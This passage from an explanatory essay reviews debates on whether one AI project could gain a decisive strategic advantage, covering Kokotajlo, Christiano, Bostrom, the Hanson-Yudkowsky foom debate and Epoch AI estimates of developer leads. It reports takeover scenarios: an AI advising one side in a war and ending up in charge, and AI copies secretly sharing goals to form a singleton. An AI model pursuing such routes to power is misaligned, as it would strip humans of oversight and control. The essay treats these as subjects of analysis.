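A project might also stay ahead by keeping its discoveries secret. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could win even if AI improved gradually. In his simple model, each project makes discoveries at its own rate and decides whether to publish them. Each can use its own secret discoveries and all published ones. The project with the most secrets can therefore use the most discoveries, even if the others combined make more.

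Suppose that ten projects each make ten discoveries a year, and only one of them keeps its discoveries secret. After three years that project can use 300 discoveries, and each of the others can use 270. Its lead has grown from 10 discoveries after the first year to 30, but the ratio has stayed at about 1.1. The advantage also depends on the others continuing to publish, because if all ten keep their discoveries secret, each has only its own 30 and none is ahead.

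Secrecy could still matter a lot if one of the 30 extra discoveries enabled much faster progress. Kokotajlo used the model to sketch how a nation, project or AI might get between about four months and three years ahead of everyone else. Such a lead would matter more the faster technology was advancing.

### From capability to power

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in a guest contribution to Katja Grace's post that even a large lead in ability doesn't automatically give a project control of the world, because the project starts out so small. He argued that new technologies usually spread, because an inventor can earn more by selling a technology to the world than by using it alone. A small group with better technology will also do research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technology is good enough to make up for the group's small size.

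Christiano estimated that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. That would give it the equivalent of only a $10 trillion budget, when the world economy was producing nearly $80 trillion a year. A thousandfold increase would still leave it smaller than the world's armed forces.

One member of the reading group replied that a project wouldn't need to match the whole economy. It could aim at a small part that matters most, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others produce. Christiano thought AI looked better suited to producing things than to fighting. He expected that a government was more likely to seize a dominant company's property by force than the company was to rob everyone else.

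Christiano did allow for an exception. If one resource suddenly became much more valuable, a company that owned 0.01% of the world's resources might end up owning 90%. The ability to do AI research could be such a resource, since it would produce most further progress in a runaway. But he thought this would happen only if the change took other people by surprise.

Bostrom's figures depend heavily on the size of the project. A project with a $100 billion budget would need to become only 100 times as productive to reach the same $10 trillion. Large projects are harder to hide, though, so governments would have more opportunity to take control of them. Bostrom expected that powerful states might do this if they saw an intelligence explosion coming, in which case the people who built the machine might not decide what to do with it.

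The Spanish conquests in the Americas are a popular example of what a small group can do with better technology. Two expeditions of a few hundred men overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires. Members of Grace's group objected that the Spanish also had many local allies and were helped by diseases to which the local people had no immunity. Kokotajlo replied in the comments that an AI could also find allies. He suggested that it might advise one side in a war between humans and somehow be in charge when the war was over.

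His reply makes the example more relevant, but it also shows that Spanish technology wasn't enough without the allies. Many of those allies hated the Aztecs and had no idea what Spanish rule would be like. People who had been warned about an AI might be more careful, although the companies and countries now competing over AI aren't very united either.

The idea assumes that an AI's copies would have unified aims, a premise that is easy to overlook. Katja Grace pointed out that the copies could together be far more capable than all of humanity and still not act as one. A company might sell the AI to thousands of customers, who would give it different goals. The technology would then have taken over the world in a sense, but most of the copies would still be working for their owners. They could form a singleton only if they secretly shared goals or one party could secretly control them all.

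Bostrom expected an AI project to be more united than a human one. Large organisations suffer from bureaucracy, leaks and rivalry because their members have interests of their own, while the parts of an AI needn't have goals that differ from those of the whole. He also thought that a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of humans to use a decisive advantage. Human leaders usually avoid a gamble with an even chance of ruin, but a machine that sought only to maximise total expected gain might accept it. The argument for unity is plausible for a well-designed machine but less convincing for one that keeps changing itself, since its parts could develop goals of their own, as Moravec's parasites do.

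Refuting the argument for a singleton wouldn't show that AI is safe. An AI that wiped out humanity along with itself would never rule anything, so it wouldn't have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose model of accelerating computers Hanson criticised in 1998, did much to spread the idea that everything depends on the first superintelligent machine. At first he didn't see that machine as a danger. In *Staring into the Singularity*, an essay he wrote as a teenager in 1996, he argued that people's only responsibility was to create something smarter than themselves, and that any later problems would be for the smarter mind to solve. He assumed then that a sufficiently intelligent machine would also work out what was right.

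By September 1998, Yudkowsky was thinking of a single project, his own. In a post collected by Finney and colleagues, he wrote that he could create a mind with superhuman scientific abilities within five years, given as much computing power as a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project. He expected the singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. Hanson observed that Yudkowsky was counting on a few big breakthroughs, while past progress in AI suggested that many small insights, which take years to accumulate, were important.

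No one gave Yudkowsky resources on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But conversational machines arrived long after supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, which suggests that Hanson's view of how AI progresses was better than Yudkowsky's.

Between 1998 and 2001 Yudkowsky changed his mind about the machine's goals. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which originally aimed to bring about the singularity sooner. A year later he published *Creating Friendly AI*, which argued that developers would have to design a machine's goals with great care. He thought a machine wouldn't be kind by default, but it also wouldn't resent its makers or crave power as people do, because those feelings come from human evolution.

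Yudkowsky still believed that the takeoff would be very fast. If one machine can overtake everybody within a year, and its goals depend on its designers, those designers may get only one chance to choose the goals correctly. He therefore worried less than Moravec did about laws, taxes and competition, which would have little time to work.

In 2007 he sorted the various ideas about the singularity into three schools, in an essay on the website of the institute that now has the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). Each school has a modest core claim and a stronger one:

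| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the future will bring more change than the past did | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict when new technologies will arrive | Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind | Nobody can predict anything about that future | Vinge |
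| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can create still smarter ones | Each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of similar size, so intelligence shoots upwards | Good and himself |

Yudkowsky argued that the three core claims support each other but the strong claims conflict. In his example, someone who predicts the year 2099 by extending today's trend in computing power past the arrival of superhuman AI has to assume that superhuman minds are predictable and won't speed up the trend. Kurzweil published a timeline for 2099, so the criticism applies to him at least in part, although his law allows the growth rate to rise.

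His classification helps sort arguments about speed and predictability, but none of its claims is about how many machines or projects will take part. An intelligence explosion could happen in one laboratory or across the whole economy, and only the first would produce a single winner.

### A singleton as protection from competition

Bostrom also worried about what would happen if no one took control. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) starts from competition among advanced minds and cites both of Moravec's books. A draft was circulating by May 2001. The paper describes two futures in which competition keeps producing more complex and capable beings but removes everything that people care about.

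In one scenario, uploaded humans copy themselves and start to outsource their mental work. They buy time on specialised programs for arithmetic and language, and eventually for making decisions about their own lives. Those who prefer to think for themselves are less efficient, so the others gradually outcompete them. In the end there may be nobody left who is conscious, and the economy would be very productive but benefit no one.

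Moravec's uploads also replace their own parts until they are no longer human. Bostrom was more concerned that such a mind might no longer be able to enjoy anything. He didn't think it mattered morally whether a mind ran on neurons or silicon.

In Bostrom's other future, the workers are conscious but have no time for friendship, music or games, because endless dull work makes them more competitive. He called beings that still value such things "eudaemonic", from the Greek word for a good life.

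People today can afford to enjoy themselves because the economy has grown faster than the population for a long time. Humans don't try to have as many children as possible, and each child takes many years to grow up, but uploads could copy themselves almost instantly. If the economy doubled every year and the number of uploads doubled every month, after one year there would be 4,096 times as many uploads but only twice as much income. The average income would have fallen to about 1/2,000 of its original level. A government that guaranteed every upload a minimum income, as Moravec's voters guarantee pensions, would soon go bankrupt unless it limited copying.

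Bostrom considered two ways to prevent this. People could try to stop ruthlessly competitive minds from arising, but he thought this was hopeless because some people alive today would gladly make thousands of copies of themselves. He thought it was more promising to change the rules so that eudaemonic minds did well. For example, a government could tax outsourcing and use the money to support people who didn't outsource everything.

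A single country couldn't sustain such policies for long, however, because they would make it less productive, and countries that cared only about output would overtake it. Bostrom wrote that selection would "simply reemerge at a higher level". He concluded that only a singleton could control the process, because it would have no outside competitors and so generosity wouldn't put it at a disadvantage.

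Moravec and Bostrom proposed almost opposite solutions to the same problem. Moravec relied on companies to hold each other in check, but in Bostrom's account those checks are part of the danger, because companies that must compete to survive can't protect anything unprofitable. Once the Exes are beyond the reach of Earth's voters, Moravec's account closely resembles Bostrom's first future.

Bostrom's conclusion holds only if competition would lead to one of these futures, and he said nobody knew whether it would. Some eudaemonic minds might survive by joining the winning side in a conflict, if members of an alliance could permanently bind themselves to protect each other. He pointed out that such an alliance would amount to a singleton, which people could have created earlier with less sacrifice and risk.

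He also argued that it would be a disaster if eudaemonic minds' share of the total kept shrinking, even if they kept everything they owned, because the rest of the universe would go to waste. Someone who cares mainly about the people who exist might reasonably disagree, since those people would be no worse off.

Bostrom acknowledged that a singleton could turn bad. If one country has a terrible government, other countries may overtake it or intervene, some of its people can leave, and reformers can use more successful countries as a model. People under a bad singleton would have none of these protections, and better surveillance might make its rule permanent.

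People can accept this argument without hoping that one AI company wins, because a singleton could also be a democratic world government or a stable alliance of leading powers. Bostrom thought a singleton created in advance might share the benefits more equally than one that grew out of a single group's technological lead. But the argument could also appeal to a company that wanted to take over, since the company could claim to be saving the world from competition.

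### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued in a long series of blog posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, about whether a single project could outrun the rest of the economy. ("Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden explosion in intelligence.) Both expected AI to bring very fast change eventually, but they disagreed about whether this would happen in one place or everywhere at once.

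Hanson started from economic history. By rough estimates, the world economy doubled every 250,000 years when humans were foragers, every 1,000 years when they were farmers, and every 15 years in the industrial era. If another such change multiplied the growth rate by a similar factor, the economy would double every few weeks or months. Hanson thought that cheap copies of human minds running on computers could cause such a change. But he expected a large part of the world to grow together, since companies and countries trade and learn from each other's inventions.

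Hanson, who had worked in AI research for nine years, also doubted that one brilliant idea could put a project far ahead. In a remark that Katja Grace quotes, he said he had never seen the choice of overall design make a huge difference among reasonable alternatives, and that for most large systems, getting many details right mattered more. If that is also true of superintelligence, a project would need a vast number of small improvements and would do better to buy or copy most of them than to find them all itself.

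Yudkowsky replied that economic history was a poor guide because human brains had done all the thinking throughout it. People invented writing, science and computers, but none of these redesigned the brain. He argued that a machine that improved its own ability to think would change the design of the mind doing the thinking, which had stayed fixed in all of Hanson's examples.

Yudkowsky's favourite comparison was between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about three or four times as large as chimpanzee brains and have much the same basic structure, yet humans went to the Moon, and chimpanzees didn't share in the benefits through trade. He also argued that AI projects with different designs would find it hard to exchange improvements, because a part that worked well in one mind might be useless in another. If so, a project that found a better way to think could keep the advantage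 to itself.

The comparison with chimpanzees is good evidence that small changes in a brain can have enormous effects. It is weaker evidence about competing projects, because chimpanzees couldn't read human research papers or hire away human engineers. Hanson's case also has a weakness, because he had only two past changes in growth to go on, and being first had large effects in both. Britain industrialised first and used its advantage to build the largest empire in history. But Germany and the United States caught up within about a century, which supports his claim that such leads don't last.

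The development of AI since 2008 gives some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network design that worked much better with language than earlier ones. Its success counts against Hanson's claim that overall design rarely makes much difference. But Google published the design, and its competitors soon adopted it, as Hanson would have expected. Developers can also transfer abilities between AI systems by training one model on another's answers, a possibility Yudkowsky didn't allow for in his argument.

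Yudkowsky later thought that ordinary improvements by human developers might cause jumps in ability large enough for a single AI to take control, even before AI began to improve itself. This makes his forecast less dependent on a chain reaction of self-improvement, but it also means the forecast has to account for leaks from human companies and competition between them. In a 2013 technical report, he discussed whether an intelligence explosion would be local or distributed and described its economics as an open problem.

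### How close the leading developers are

Epoch AI, which compiles the capabilities index, also measures how long one group of developers takes to catch up with another. In January 2026 it estimated that the best Chinese models had been about seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023. American companies have also repeatedly overtaken each other during that time. These gaps fall within the range of a few months to a few years that Bostrom found for earlier technologies, and they suggest that no developer has yet turned a lead into a monopoly. But the estimates rely mainly on released models, so they could miss a large lead inside a company, and test scores don't show whether a better model would give its owner power over anyone. The estimates also can't establish that the gaps will remain harmless. In the example of the two projects, the leader is only 1.5 times as capable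 as the follower after a year of accelerating growth, compared with a constant 1.4 under steady doubling. An observer at that point could easily conclude that neither project was pulling away, but eleven months later the ratio reaches 7.
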